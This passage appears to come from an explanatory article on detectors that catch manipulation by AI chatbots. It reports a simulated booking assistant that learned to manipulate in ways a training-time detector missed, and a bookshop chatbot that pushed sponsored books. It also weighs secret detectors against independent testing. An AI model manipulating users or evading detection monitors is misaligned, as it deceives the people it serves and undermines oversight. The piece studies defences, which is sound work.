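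Developers could cause the same problem by accident. Davidson suggests using detectors to penalise manipulation when training chatbots. The chatbot may learn to be honest, or it may learn to manipulate in ways the detector misses, as the simulated booking assistant did when researchers filtered out its lies. Developers could guard against this by using some detectors only to test the chatbot after training.

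A detector that can be evaded may still be useful. If the most effective methods are also the easiest to detect, manipulators will have to use weaker ones. The chatbot in the sponsored bookshop sold fewer sponsored books when it had to be subtle. Davidson thinks people may be especially vulnerable to a few methods, in which case blocking those would help a great deal even if others remained. Nobody knows whether this is true of methods AI has not yet found.

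Keeping a detector secret and changing it often would make it harder to train against. But a secret detector could not safely run on people's own devices, where a manipulator could copy it and test drafts without limit. Secrecy also makes the detector harder to trust, since whoever runs it could have it flag a rival's honest advice and ignore an ally's manipulation. Independent researchers could test it without receiving a copy by submitting honest and manipulative conversations they had written themselves. They could then publish how often it missed manipulation or raised a false alarm, though their results would cover only the kinds of manipulation they knew how to write.
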